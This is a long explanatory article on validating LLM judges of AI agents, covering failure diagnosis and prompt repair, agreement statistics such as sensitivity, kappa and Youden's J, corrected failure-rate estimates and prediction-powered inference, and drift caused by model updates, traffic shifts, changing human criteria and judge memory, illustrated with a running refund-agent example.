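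Judges explained some failures better when they could compare the failed run with a successful one. In each of 26 pairs of runs, one model had completed a task and another had failed it. A judge that saw both runs gave a better explanation than a judge that saw only the failed run in 12 pairs, and an equally good one in the other 14. In one task, an agent had to find out whether anyone had answered a question about a T-shirt fading in the wash. The judge that saw only the failed run blamed a planning agent for producing no output, while the judge that saw both found that the failed agent had looked at product reviews instead of answers to the question. The researchers rated these explanations themselves and did not test them by replay.

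They then revised CUGA's prompts to address the kinds of problems they had found. Among other changes, they corrected examples that contradicted the instructions and made variable names consistent. They measured the results on 204 tasks involving the software platform GitLab, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Original prompts | Final prompts |
|---|---|---|
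| GPT-4o | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 46% |
| Mistral Medium | 35% | 42% |

The problems came from a different benchmark, so the improvements did not depend on fitting the prompts to the same failures. A task-by-task count shows few regressions. GPT-4o solved ten tasks it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved. Llama gained 12 tasks and lost 4, and Mistral gained 8 and lost 2. Mistral's counts imply an improvement from about 37% to 40%, which is smaller than the one in the table.

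People chose and wrote the revisions, so the results show that engineers could use the diagnoses, not that AgentFixer can repair an agent by itself. Mulian and colleagues also did not compare their prompts with ones engineers improved without the tools, so some of the gain may come from the extra attention the prompts received.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair* includes a stricter comparison, though for repairs to single runs. For each flagged run, it tried several repairs from the same point, with a simple retry as the control. The repair labeled "located" raised the overall success rate on 120 runs from 52% to 73%, fixing 25 failed runs without breaking any correct ones. Another repair directed the agent to a calculator it already had, which should have fixed the most common error, faulty arithmetic. In a test on 55 failed runs, that repair was not reliably better than a simple retry.

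## Checking the judge against human labels

Replay can test what caused a failure, but a team also needs to know how often its judge is right about whether a run failed. To measure this, the team samples traces, has people label each one as a success or a failure without seeing the judge's verdicts, and compares the labels with the verdicts.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, checked its judge against labels from three experts. The experts independently labeled 100 runs from five agent setups without seeing the judge's verdicts. They had the same information as the judge, including its instructions, the completion criteria and a record of what each run changed in the database.

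The workflow in Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* has experts review each trace alongside the judge's assessment. This collects corrections quickly, but a reviewer who sees the judge's verdict first may simply accept it, so the agreement measured between the judge and people will probably be too high.

Giving human experts exactly what the judge had tests its reasoning fairly, but the experts will miss any information the judge lacked. If a bank rejects a refund after the trace ends, the expert and the judge will agree on the wrong verdict. In *AI Evals*, their collection of answers to common questions, Husain and Shankar advise showing experts the trace and its outcome, such as the email or the database update. A shop that wants to know how many customers got the wrong refund needs labels based on its payment records.

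### Sensitivity, specificity, precision and kappa

Suppose the refund judge reads 1,000 traces and flags 120 of them as failures. If people could check all 1,000, they might find this:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run failed | 74 | 19 | 93 |
| Run succeeded | 46 | 861 | 907 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come from this table:

```
sensitivity (recall) = 74 / 93    ≈ 0.80   share of failures that the judge flags
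specificity          = 861 / 907  ≈ 0.95   share of successes that the judge passes
precision            = 74 / 120   ≈ 0.62   share of flags that are right
raw agreement        = 935 / 1000 ≈ 0.94   share of all verdicts that are right
```

The raw agreement of 94% sounds excellent, but a judge that passed every run would agree with people 91% of the time and never find a failure. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance if each flagged the same share of runs as before, but at random:

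```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

chance agreement = 0.093 · 0.12 + 0.907 · 0.88 ≈ 0.81
kappa            = (0.935 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.66
```

A judge that passes everything has a kappa of zero. But kappa also depends on how common failures are, and so does precision. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 would get these results on three different agents:

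| Share of runs that fail | Raw agreement | Raw agreement if it passed everything | Kappa | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 0.75 | 94% |
| 9.3% | 94% | 91% | 0.66 | 62% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% | 0.22 | 14% |

As failures become rarer, the judge's raw agreement with human labels goes up, while most of its flags become false alarms. A team that tests its judge on a balanced set of examples and then runs it on an agent that seldom fails should expect a far larger share of flags to be false alarms than the test suggested.

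Sensitivity and specificity don't have this problem, because each looks at only one kind of run. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend combining them into Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses at random has a J of 0. They compare two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule:

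| | Violations caught | False alarms | Precision | Raw agreement | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

Judge B has higher raw agreement and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). Collot and colleagues still prefer judge A, which has the higher J, because they want to compare models. If one model breaks the rule ten percentage points more often than another, a judge will on average measure a gap of only J times ten points, so a higher J makes real differences easier to see. A team that uses a judge for debugging might still choose B, because judge A finds 16 more violations but also raises 64 more false alarms that someone has to read.

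A specificity of 0.95 may also be optimistic for difficult work. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a test of recent judges on expert-labeled runs of web agents. The LLM judges' specificity for failures was only 35% to 65%, meaning they recognized that share of the successful runs as successes. They detected repetition well, with F1 scores of 84% to 90%, but scored only 27% to 34% on unintended side effects. A refund for the wrong order is more like a side effect than repetition. The judges were given shortened reasoning and no screenshots, which probably lowered their scores, and the test included only 19 runs with side effects.

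### Why unflagged traces belong in the sample

Labeling only the flagged traces, where most of the known failures are, measures the judge's precision but not its sensitivity, because the 19 failures it missed are among the 880 traces it passed.

A team can still label flagged traces at a higher rate if it corrects for the difference afterward. Suppose people label 100 of the 120 flagged traces and 200 of the 880 others, and find 62 failures in the first group and four in the second. Scaled up to all the traces, that is about 74 failures among the flagged ones and 18 among the unflagged ones, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 74 out of 92, or about 81%. The uncorrected counts would give 62 out of 66, or 94%.

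This estimate is based on only four missed failures. Finding four in 200 is consistent with a true share from about 0.5% to 5%, which would put the sensitivity between 63% and 94%. Counting missed failures takes a lot of labeling because they are scattered among so many good runs.

A shortcut is to read the traces that look most suspicious, such as very long runs or those with customer complaints. Husain and Shankar recommend this for finding rare failures, but they also tell teams to keep some random traces in every batch. A classifier mostly flags known kinds of problems, and complaints miss whatever customers don't report. Teams also can't estimate how common a failure is from suspicious traces alone.

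*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the judge score every case and people label a subsample, with more labels for the kinds of cases where the judge's scores predict human labels poorly. For the refund agent, these might be cases where the customer has several open orders.

### Estimating the true failure rate

The judge flagged 12% of the traces, but 12% is not the failure rate. The flagged share, q, includes the failures that the judge caught and its false alarms. If p is the true failure rate, then:

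```
q = sensitivity · p + (1 − specificity) · (1 − p)
```

Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

```
p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
  = (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1)
  = 0.07 / 0.75 ≈ 0.093
```

About 9.3% of the 1,000 runs failed. The judge caught 80% of those failures, or about 75, so roughly 45 of its flags (about 38%) were false. The correction estimates how many flags are wrong but not which ones, so someone still has to read the flagged runs.

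Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the raw share can be too high or too low. With this judge, it is too high when fewer than 20% of runs fail and too low when more do. The judge would still flag about 5% of runs from an agent that never failed, so a team that watched only the raw share could spend months trying to fix failures that don't exist.

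### How uncertain the estimate is

The figure of 9.3% treats the judge's sensitivity and specificity as known. In practice they come from a labeled sample, and errors in them carry over into the result. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

```
Var(p) = [ q(1 − q)/n
           + (1 − p)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/m_success
           + p² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m_fail ]
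         / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²
```

Here n is the number of traces that only the judge has read, and m_success and m_fail are the numbers of labeled successes and failures. Suppose n is 1,000 and people have labeled 100 successes and 100 failures. With Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 2% to 15%, so reporting that the agent fails 9.3% of the time would be far too precise.

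Most of this uncertainty comes from the specificity, because more than 900 of the 1,000 runs succeeded and a small change in the false alarm rate affects all of them. Labeling more successes than failures therefore reduces the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In the refund example, their rule gives nearly four labeled successes for every labeled failure.

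If people label 200 traces anyway, they could pick the traces at random, count the failures and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues show that this is sometimes more precise than correcting the judge's estimate. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven judges was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

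Another method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust them:

```
p = share of labeled traces that failed
    + λ · (share flagged among the other traces
           − share flagged among the labeled traces)
```

Suppose 10% of the labeled traces failed, and the judge flagged 14% of the labeled traces and 12% of the unlabeled ones. The labeled sample probably contains slightly more failures than usual by chance, so the method lowers the estimate. With λ at 0.5, which is about the best value here, the estimate is 9%. For a poor judge, λ is near zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

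Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference gives more precise estimates than the older correction when the labeled traces are a random sample. Their variance formulas give the following results for the refund judge. The margins are for 95% confidence, and λ has its best value:

| Method | Margin with 200 random labels and 1,000 judged traces | Labels needed for a margin of 2 points, with 10,000 judged traces |
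|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.0 points | about 810 |
| Correction formula | ±5.2 points | about 1,200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 points | about 460 |

The judge thus makes 200 human labels as useful as about 320, but it is far from replacing people. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, considers this worthwhile when the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's is at least 0.4, and considers the judge too poor to use below 0.2. The refund judge scores about 0.45. Arawjo's software also does not calculate any statistics from fewer than 15 human labels.

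Prediction-powered inference, in this basic form, gives a biased estimate if failures are more common in the labeled sample than in the traffic, for instance because the team deliberately collected failures. The older correction formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the sample and the traffic.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

The judge's sensitivity and specificity may well differ between two versions of an agent. Suppose the shop switches the refund agent to a new model that fails just as often but writes in a style that leads the judge to flag more successful runs, so that specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. The judge now flags 16.5% of runs. If the team corrects this figure with the old specificity, it will estimate a failure rate of 15.4% instead of 9.3% and may abandon a model that is no worse than the old one.

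*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case in real data. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could hardly distinguish correct from incorrect answers for Gemma (J = 0.09) but did better for Qwen (J = 0.38). Prediction-powered inference estimates, using separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

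Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's J for each model and the difference between the two values, all with confidence intervals. When J is low or the difference is large, he advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favorable result. Because J can differ between models, a team also can't label one version of its agent and assume the judge is equally accurate on the next.

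A judge can agree closely with people and still make two equally good systems look different. Arawjo simulated pairs of equally good systems and counted how often a statistical test on the judge's scores found a difference. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, these false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a judge that tracks people closely adds little noise, so even a small bias toward one system can look significant. The risk was smaller but still present with pass-or-fail verdicts and kappa.

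### When the labelers disagree

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and also suppose that the labelers have already settled any disagreement. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two to four graduate students used video and screenshots to label each of 931 runs by phone-operating agents. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, and they settled the rest by discussion. A judge that matched one student's labels 88% of the time would therefore have done about as well as another student.

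Even a few labeling mistakes can distort the results when failures are rare. If the refund labelers wrongly fail 2% of the successful runs, they add about 18 false failures to the 93 real ones. The judge correctly passes nearly all of these 18, but each of those passes counts as a miss, so its measured sensitivity drops from 80% to about 68%.

Husain and Shankar think one expert is enough for most small and medium-sized companies. If several people are needed, they should label the same traces independently, measure their agreement with kappa, and discuss their differences. The team then adds a rule to the criteria for each disputed case and relabels the affected traces. If people still disagree, the expert decides and records why.

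Using a single expert makes the labels faster to produce and easier to act on, but it can hide inconsistencies like those Honeycomb's expert found in his own grading. A team can test for them by having the expert relabel some old traces without seeing the earlier labels.

Sometimes more than one label is reasonable. Suppose a customer asks for a refund one day after the 30-day period ends, and the agent grants it as a gesture of goodwill. One manager might fail the run for breaking the policy, while another passes it for good service. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that making each person choose one label discards the information that both are acceptable. It suggests letting people select every reasonable label, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for its use.

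Allowing for several reasonable answers can change which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and the judge picked by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one picked when they allowed for several reasonable answers. People and models may resolve the same ambiguity differently, so a judge can lose points on cases where its answer was acceptable. Toxicity is more subjective than whether the right order got a refund, so the effect is probably smaller for many agent errors.

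### Keeping the test labels out of memory

The labels used to test a judge should not be used to develop it, so Husain and Shankar reserve some labeled traces for one final check. Each time an engineer changes the judge after looking at its results on the other traces, the judge fits those traces a little more closely, even if none of them appears in the prompt. According to Arawjo, evaluation tools rarely separate the data used to adjust a judge from the data used to test it.

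Memory makes this separation harder. If a manager labels the kettle run as a failure and the system stores it, a later test on that run shows only that the judge can look up an answer, as with MemAlign's high scores on stored examples. The label can also remain in a general guideline after someone has deleted the case. A very similar stored trace, such as a second complaint from the same customer about the same kettle, can reveal the answer even if the test trace was never in memory.

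The safest test uses traces that were recorded after the newest memory entry and come from customers whose traces aren't in the memory. The memory stays fixed during the test so that the judge can't store what it learns from earlier test traces and use it on later ones. Afterward, the team can add the labels to the memory, but it then needs newly labeled traces for the next test.

A team can therefore use each label for only one purpose at a time. For systems that combine several judges, *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides a fixed number of human labels among proposing combinations of judges, fitting the rule that combines their verdicts, and choosing the best candidate, with a separate set for the final test. A team with 100 labels and a judge with memory faces a similar choice. If it puts all 100 into the memory, the judge may improve, but the team will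 have no labels left to measure by how much.

### Whether teams can drop hand-written evaluations

Husain and Shankar argue that an expert has to read traces and define what counts as a failure before anyone builds a judge, mainly because people discover their own standards by reading. In their example, a support agent passes refund requests to staff, as the company's policy requires. A reviewer might realize how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations. A judge that applied the policy would pass all of those conversations. On hamel.dev, Husain describes building a judge as a way to trick people into looking carefully at their data.

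They also disagree with the design of general judges like Percival. They think the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many kinds of error. They recommend a separate judge for each important failure type, given only the parts of the trace it needs, because irrelevant text can make its verdicts worse. Arize's argument against fixed templates supports using a more general judge. A narrow judge is easier to test and improve, but it can't report a type of failure that nobody has assigned to it.

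Builders of automated judges reply that experts can't read enough traces to keep up. Husain and Shankar suggest reviewing at least 100 new traces every two to four weeks. For an agent that handles 5,000 requests a day, that is about one trace in a thousand. ZeroEval, a startup that sells self-improving judges, argues that constantly collecting labeled data and writing evaluators takes too much work, especially for agents that make dozens of tool calls.

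Hand-written checks can also be wrong. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts reviewed web agents' runs from existing benchmarks. The benchmarks' rule-based checks passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The LLM judges of the time passed more of them, but at least 30% of the runs they passed were failures.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Like ZeroEval, Husain and Shankar say that teams can't foresee how an agent will fail, and they advise against writing evaluators for imagined errors. Once a person has read the first 30 traces, Husain and Shankar accept using an AI assistant to search the rest for similar problems. ZeroEval still expects developers to define the initial criteria and people to label the judge's mistakes. The two sides disagree about who should discover new kinds of failure. One test would be to give an expert and a judge the same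 unread traces and compare the serious failures each finds. ZeroEval's launch post includes no such test, and Husain's case rests mainly on his experience with clients.

The approaches also appear to need very different numbers of labels:

| Approach | Human labels | What the labels are for |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-led, with one judge per failure type | 100 traces read, then 100 to 200 labels per type | Finding failures, then building and testing each judge |
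| General judge corrected by people (Databricks) | At least 10 traces, preferably 50 to 100 | Teaching the judge |
| General judge used as supplied | None | – |

But only the first row includes labels for testing. Going by the refund example, a team with a general judge needs about 200 more labels to measure its agent's failure rate to within three or four percentage points. That is still far fewer than the 600 to 1,200 that six separate judges would need.

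But those 200 labels would provide little evidence of how well the judge catches any particular type of failure. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 30 failures of each type in the final test set. If the agent refunds the wrong order in 1% of runs, people would have to read about 3,000 random traces to find 30 examples. They could instead search for likely cases or plant errors in successful runs, but both require someone to decide in advance which failure to look for. A general judge therefore needs fewer labels partly because nobody measures how well it catches each type of error.

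A validation sample is therefore much like a small hand-written evaluation. Both need someone who knows the business to decide what is acceptable, and both can miss rare failures. The main differences are that the sample's cases come from real traffic instead of being made up by an engineer, and that its labels test the judge, not the agent. The labels are also harder to reuse, because a label on the kettle run applies only to that run, while a test case such as "a customer with two orders complains about one" works on every new version of the agent.

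## How judgments drift over time

A labeled sample measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity at one point in time. Both can change later, even if nobody edits the judge's prompt. The provider may update the model behind the judge, customers may make different requests, people at the shop may change what they count as an error, and the judge's memory may accumulate wrong or outdated entries.

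A dashboard that shows only the share of flagged runs can't distinguish any of these changes from a change in the agent. Suppose the refund agent still fails in 9.3% of runs and the judge still catches 80% of the failures, but a model update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90. For every 1,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that the judge flags | 74 | 74 |
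| Successes that the judge flags | 45 | 91 |
| Share of runs flagged | 12% | 16.5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 62% | 45% |

The agent seems to have become much worse when it hasn't, and correcting the failure rate doesn't fix this if the team still uses the judge's old specificity. The team might then undo a harmless change to the agent and see no improvement.

Drift can also hide a real problem. If the agent's failure rate rises to 15% while the judge's sensitivity falls to 0.52, the judge still flags about 12% of runs, so the dashboard shows no change.

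### When the model changes

Companies often call a judge's model by a name that the provider can switch to a newer version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes on essay scoring. In four of them, the judge's agreement with human graders clearly changed, rising in some and falling in others. For example, it rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

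LLM judges of research papers have shifted much further. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gave the same submissions to earlier and later versions of Claude Opus and Gemini. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between the Claude versions and 53 between the Gemini versions. Re-running the same version changed at most five verdicts, so chance can't explain the drop.

An average can miss a more serious change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored machine learning proposals. Qwen became more lenient. Gemma became stricter on a specially built test set, but the shift was smaller and uncertain on a broader set. After its update, Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote specific comments on each one, so someone who read a few of them would probably have thought the judge was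 working.

Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 test calls before a team switches versions. The right response depends on what has changed:

| Change | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is stricter or more lenient overall | Scores move, but the order of cases stays much the same | Adjust the scores or the threshold |
| The judge weighs things differently | Cases change places | Score the old cases again, or keep the old judge |
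| The judge no longer separates cases | Most cases get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

A pass-or-fail judge needs a similar trace-by-trace comparison. The old and new versions of the refund judge might each flag 120 of the same 1,000 runs but agree on only 80, and the totals would not show that each version flagged 40 runs the other passed.

The test cases also have to resemble real traffic. When Zhang and Yang applied their test to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it correctly showed that the newer model was stricter. But the two versions gave scores on opposite sides of the threshold for 12.5% of the test cases and 33% of a larger set, so the test understated how often they disagreed.

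A team can avoid surprise updates by requesting a fixed version of the model, at least until the provider retires it. Its verdicts will still vary somewhat between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), re-running a fixed judge changed 5.16% of its verdicts with one version of Claude Sonnet and 14.71% with another. A few changed verdicts are therefore not evidence of drift.

A second model cannot safely replace human labels as a check on the first. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that model judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgment.

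### When the traffic changes

A judge's specificity is an average over many kinds of run, so it can change when the mix of runs changes. Suppose the refund judge has a specificity of 0.96 for customers with one open order and 0.86 for customers with several. If 10% of the successful runs involve several open orders, overall specificity is 0.95. If that share rises to 60% during a holiday sale, overall specificity falls to 0.90.

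This is the same drop as in the model update, although the judge hasn't changed. The agent may also fail more often during the sale, because it can only mix up orders when a customer has more than one. The dashboard would combine the two effects.

Tracking each kind of request separately helps detect drift. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild fall in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, while one that tracked each topic separately did.

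Separate figures for each kind of request only cover the kinds the team already knows about. If customers start asking for refunds to gift cards, someone has to read new traces to learn how well the judge handles those requests. Latitude advises checking a judge against human reviewers every month and after any change to the model or a prompt. This is sensible, but Latitude gives no measurements to support a monthly schedule, and a shop whose traffic changes suddenly would need to check sooner.

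### When people change their minds

If people discover their standards by reading traces, as Husain and Shankar argue, those standards can keep changing. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this "criteria drift". The study found that developers quickly revised their criteria as they graded outputs, and that reading the outputs helped them do so. It compares them to teachers who update a grading rubric after seeing the same mistakes in many assignments. The developers also graded inconsistently.

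People's criteria depend partly on the outputs they have seen, so a new version of the agent can change those criteria. A support manager may not think about whether the agent should apologize until a new model stops apologizing.

A change in criteria can make an unchanged judge look much worse. Suppose the manager used to accept refunds that the agent granted a day late as a goodwill gesture, but now counts them as errors. If these refunds make up 5% of the runs she used to pass, the number of failures per 1,000 runs rises from 93 to about 138. The judge still applies the old standard and passes nearly all of the late refunds, so it catches only about 77 of the 138 failures. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 55%, while the share of runs it flags stays at 12%.

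*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), a later study, also found that participants adapted their criteria as they reviewed outputs, but it raises the possibility that they were only responding to those particular outputs and hadn't made a lasting change of mind. A manager who happens to read ten rude conversations in a row may add a rule about tone that she wouldn't have added after reading a different ten. Before changing the judge, the team could ask her to apply the new rule to another random sample and see if she still agrees with it.

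*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) starts from criteria drift and presents Attune, a tool that helps people derive scoring rules from examples. Attune's designers argue that people also have to compare examples with different scores, so that the rules explain what separates one score from the next.

Having experts relabel old traces without seeing their earlier labels tests their consistency and can also reveal a change in criteria. If the manager now fails late refunds that she passed in March, the standard has changed. Every label should therefore have a date and a note of which criteria applied, so that the team doesn't mix labels from two standards.

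The judge may also ignore the new standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the grading criterion while keeping the medical conversation and the response the same. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral 7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been unclear. Even so, a team that edits its judge's instructions should check that the affected verdicts change.

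### How a wrong verdict spreads

Suppose the judge passes the kettle run and stores it as an example of a well-handled refund. The next day, the agent mixes up a toaster and a fan. The search for similar cases returns the kettle run, a nearly identical case with a passing verdict, so the judge passes the new run and stores it too. After a week, the closest matches for any mixed-up order may all be wrong verdicts that seem to confirm one another. A model that summarizes the memory might then write a rule that a refund is fine if the agent confirmed the customer's identity and checked the policy.

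Direct evidence that bad memories harm judges is limited. One misleading case removed most of AgentAuditor's gain from memory, but the drop that Zhuge and colleagues measured was too small to be conclusive. Neither experiment followed a judge over months of its own verdicts.

Experiments with agents have followed errors for longer. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied three agents that stored their past work and used similar cases as examples. One answered questions about medical records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on networks. Their success rates depended heavily on what they stored:

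| What the agent added to its memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that an LLM approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that matched the known answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether the stored output was right or wrong. All three agents did worse when they stored every run than when they stored nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. Storing only the runs that an LLM approved helped a great deal with medical records, but the driving agent did better with its original memory.

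If judges behave similarly, a judge that stores all its own verdicts would match the second row, and one that stores only verdicts people have confirmed would be closer to the last row. The results come from GPT-4o-mini, and current models may copy bad examples less readily.

Deleting a bad entry may not remove its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule can shape an agent's later runs, which the agent then summarizes into a new rule with the same fault. If the shop deletes the rule about identity checks, the judge still has the verdicts it reached under that rule, and the next summary could recreate the rule. Wang and colleagues found associations between old and new faulty rules but didn't prove that one caused the other.

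One tested remedy is for the agent to keep records of its runs, write fresh guidance for each task and then discard that guidance. Discarding the guidance worked better than storing it in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. A judge could do the same by keeping labeled traces and working out the relevant rule each time. This would take more computation than reading a stored guideline, and people would have no permanent list of rules to check.

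A bad memory can also go unnoticed. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) planted errors in the memories of two small chat models. The errors could disappear from the models' ordinary replies while remaining in memory, and targeted questions often brought them back. A refund judge with a bad rule might similarly seem fine until a customer with two orders complains. The team can test for this with traces chosen to trigger the rule.

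It is hard to trace a failure back to the memory operation that caused it. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) collected 160 failures from systems that answer questions using a memory. Their best method found the faulty operation in 46% of cases.

### Rules that go out of date

A correct memory can become wrong when the rules it relied on change. If the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, a stored case from last year that approves a refund after 20 days is no longer a good example. The search may still return it because it closely resembles a new request. *PACMI* (2026) makes this point about agents with long-term memories. It also notes that outdated memories can remain useful. For example, a judge reviewing a run from last year should apply last year's policy.

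Adding the new rule may not be enough if the old one remains. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants on 400 scenarios in which new information made a memory invalid. Models that recognized a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information, and they were easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. A customer in a refund trace may make the same kind of assumption by writing that she is "still within the 30 days".

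Each rule therefore needs a start date and, once the shop replaces it, an end date. The judge can then select the rules that were in force on the date of the run before it searches for similar cases. This would also resolve some conflicts between memories, but if two managers disagree about the current policy, someone has to settle the disagreement before either view goes into memory.

Automatic deletion is riskier. Xiong and colleagues tried deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results:

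```
delete record i if   it has been retrieved more than n times
                     and (1/k) · Σ_j u_j ≤ β
```

Here k is the number of times the agent has retrieved the record, u_j is the score of the j-th run that used it, and β is the lowest acceptable average. Deletion raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% when the scores were based on known answers, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% when the scores came from an LLM, because the LLM sometimes removed good examples. A judge that grades its own memories could make the same mistake, so its deletions should depend on verdicts that people have checked.

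Xiong and colleagues also reordered the tasks for two of the agents so that they faced one kind at a time. Performance generally stayed close to its level with mixed tasks. That is encouraging for agents whose traffic changes, but the agents in this test again used known answers to choose and delete records, and a deployed judge rarely has those answers.

Updating the judge's model can cause further trouble, because the new model has to use notes the old one wrote. He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested 11 memory systems for personal assistants in *Memory Tax*. When a different model read the stored memory, many systems' results varied more than those of a simple search through the original conversations. On one of the three benchmarks, the simple search also beat all 11 systems, whichever of three models they used. A team should therefore test a new judge model with the existing memory,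 and consider rebuilding the memory from the original traces.

### Privacy and retention limits

The original traces may no longer exist. The kettle run contains the customer's name, her email address and what she bought. Many companies delete such records after a fixed period, and privacy laws can require it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, lets organizations keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often ask for its deletion.

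Deleting the trace from the log doesn't delete the copy in the judge's memory or the details that a model put in a summary. To delete those too, the shop needs a record of which memories came from which trace. *PACMI* proposes a graph of such links so that a system can find everything that depends on an outdated piece of evidence, and the same links could help with a customer's deletion request. MemAlign similarly removes what it learned from a deleted trace.

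Deleting old traces also makes drift harder to detect. The shop can use labeled traces from January to check the judge in December only if it can keep them that long. Replacing names and addresses with invented ones may help, because the judge could still see that a customer complained about a kettle and got a refund for a lamp. But free text can identify people in unexpected ways, so removing names is not always enough.

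If the team has to delete some of the labeled traces, it can first add replacements and run the same judge on both sets. Otherwise, a difference between the old and new traces could be mistaken for a change in the judge.

### Finding out what changed

Suppose the share of flagged refund runs has risen from 12% to 16.5%. The team can first run today's judge on 1,000 traces from last month. If it flags about 165 of them instead of the original 120, the judge has changed, because the traces are the same. This test doesn't need human labels, but the team needs them afterward to tell whether the extra flags are false alarms or real failures that the old judge missed.

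If the old traces give the same result as before, the cause probably lies in the new traffic or the agent. People then have to label a random sample of new traces. Four checks together cover most of the possibilities:

| Check | Model change | Traffic change | Change in people's criteria | Memory change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the judge again on old traces | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Have people relabel old traces | No | No | Yes | No |
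| Have people label new traces | Yes, if accuracy changes | Yes, if accuracy changes | Yes, if accuracy changes | Yes, if accuracy changes |
| Compare the judge with a copy that has no memory | No | No | No | Yes |

Labels on new traces can reveal all four kinds of drift, but they don't identify the cause and can miss moderate changes. With 200 random labels before the model update and 200 after it, a team would fail to confirm the drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 about half the time. Comparing two judges on the same set of old traces can detect smaller changes, because differences between the traces no longer add noise.

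Li turned the first check into a continuous test. While a judge scored new responses from an AI assistant, it also regularly scored responses from a fixed set with human labels. For each one, Li's method measures the gap between the two scores and bets that the judge has changed:

```
g_i = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2
e_i = 1 + λ_i · (g_0 − g_i)
W_n = e_1 · e_2 · … · e_n
```

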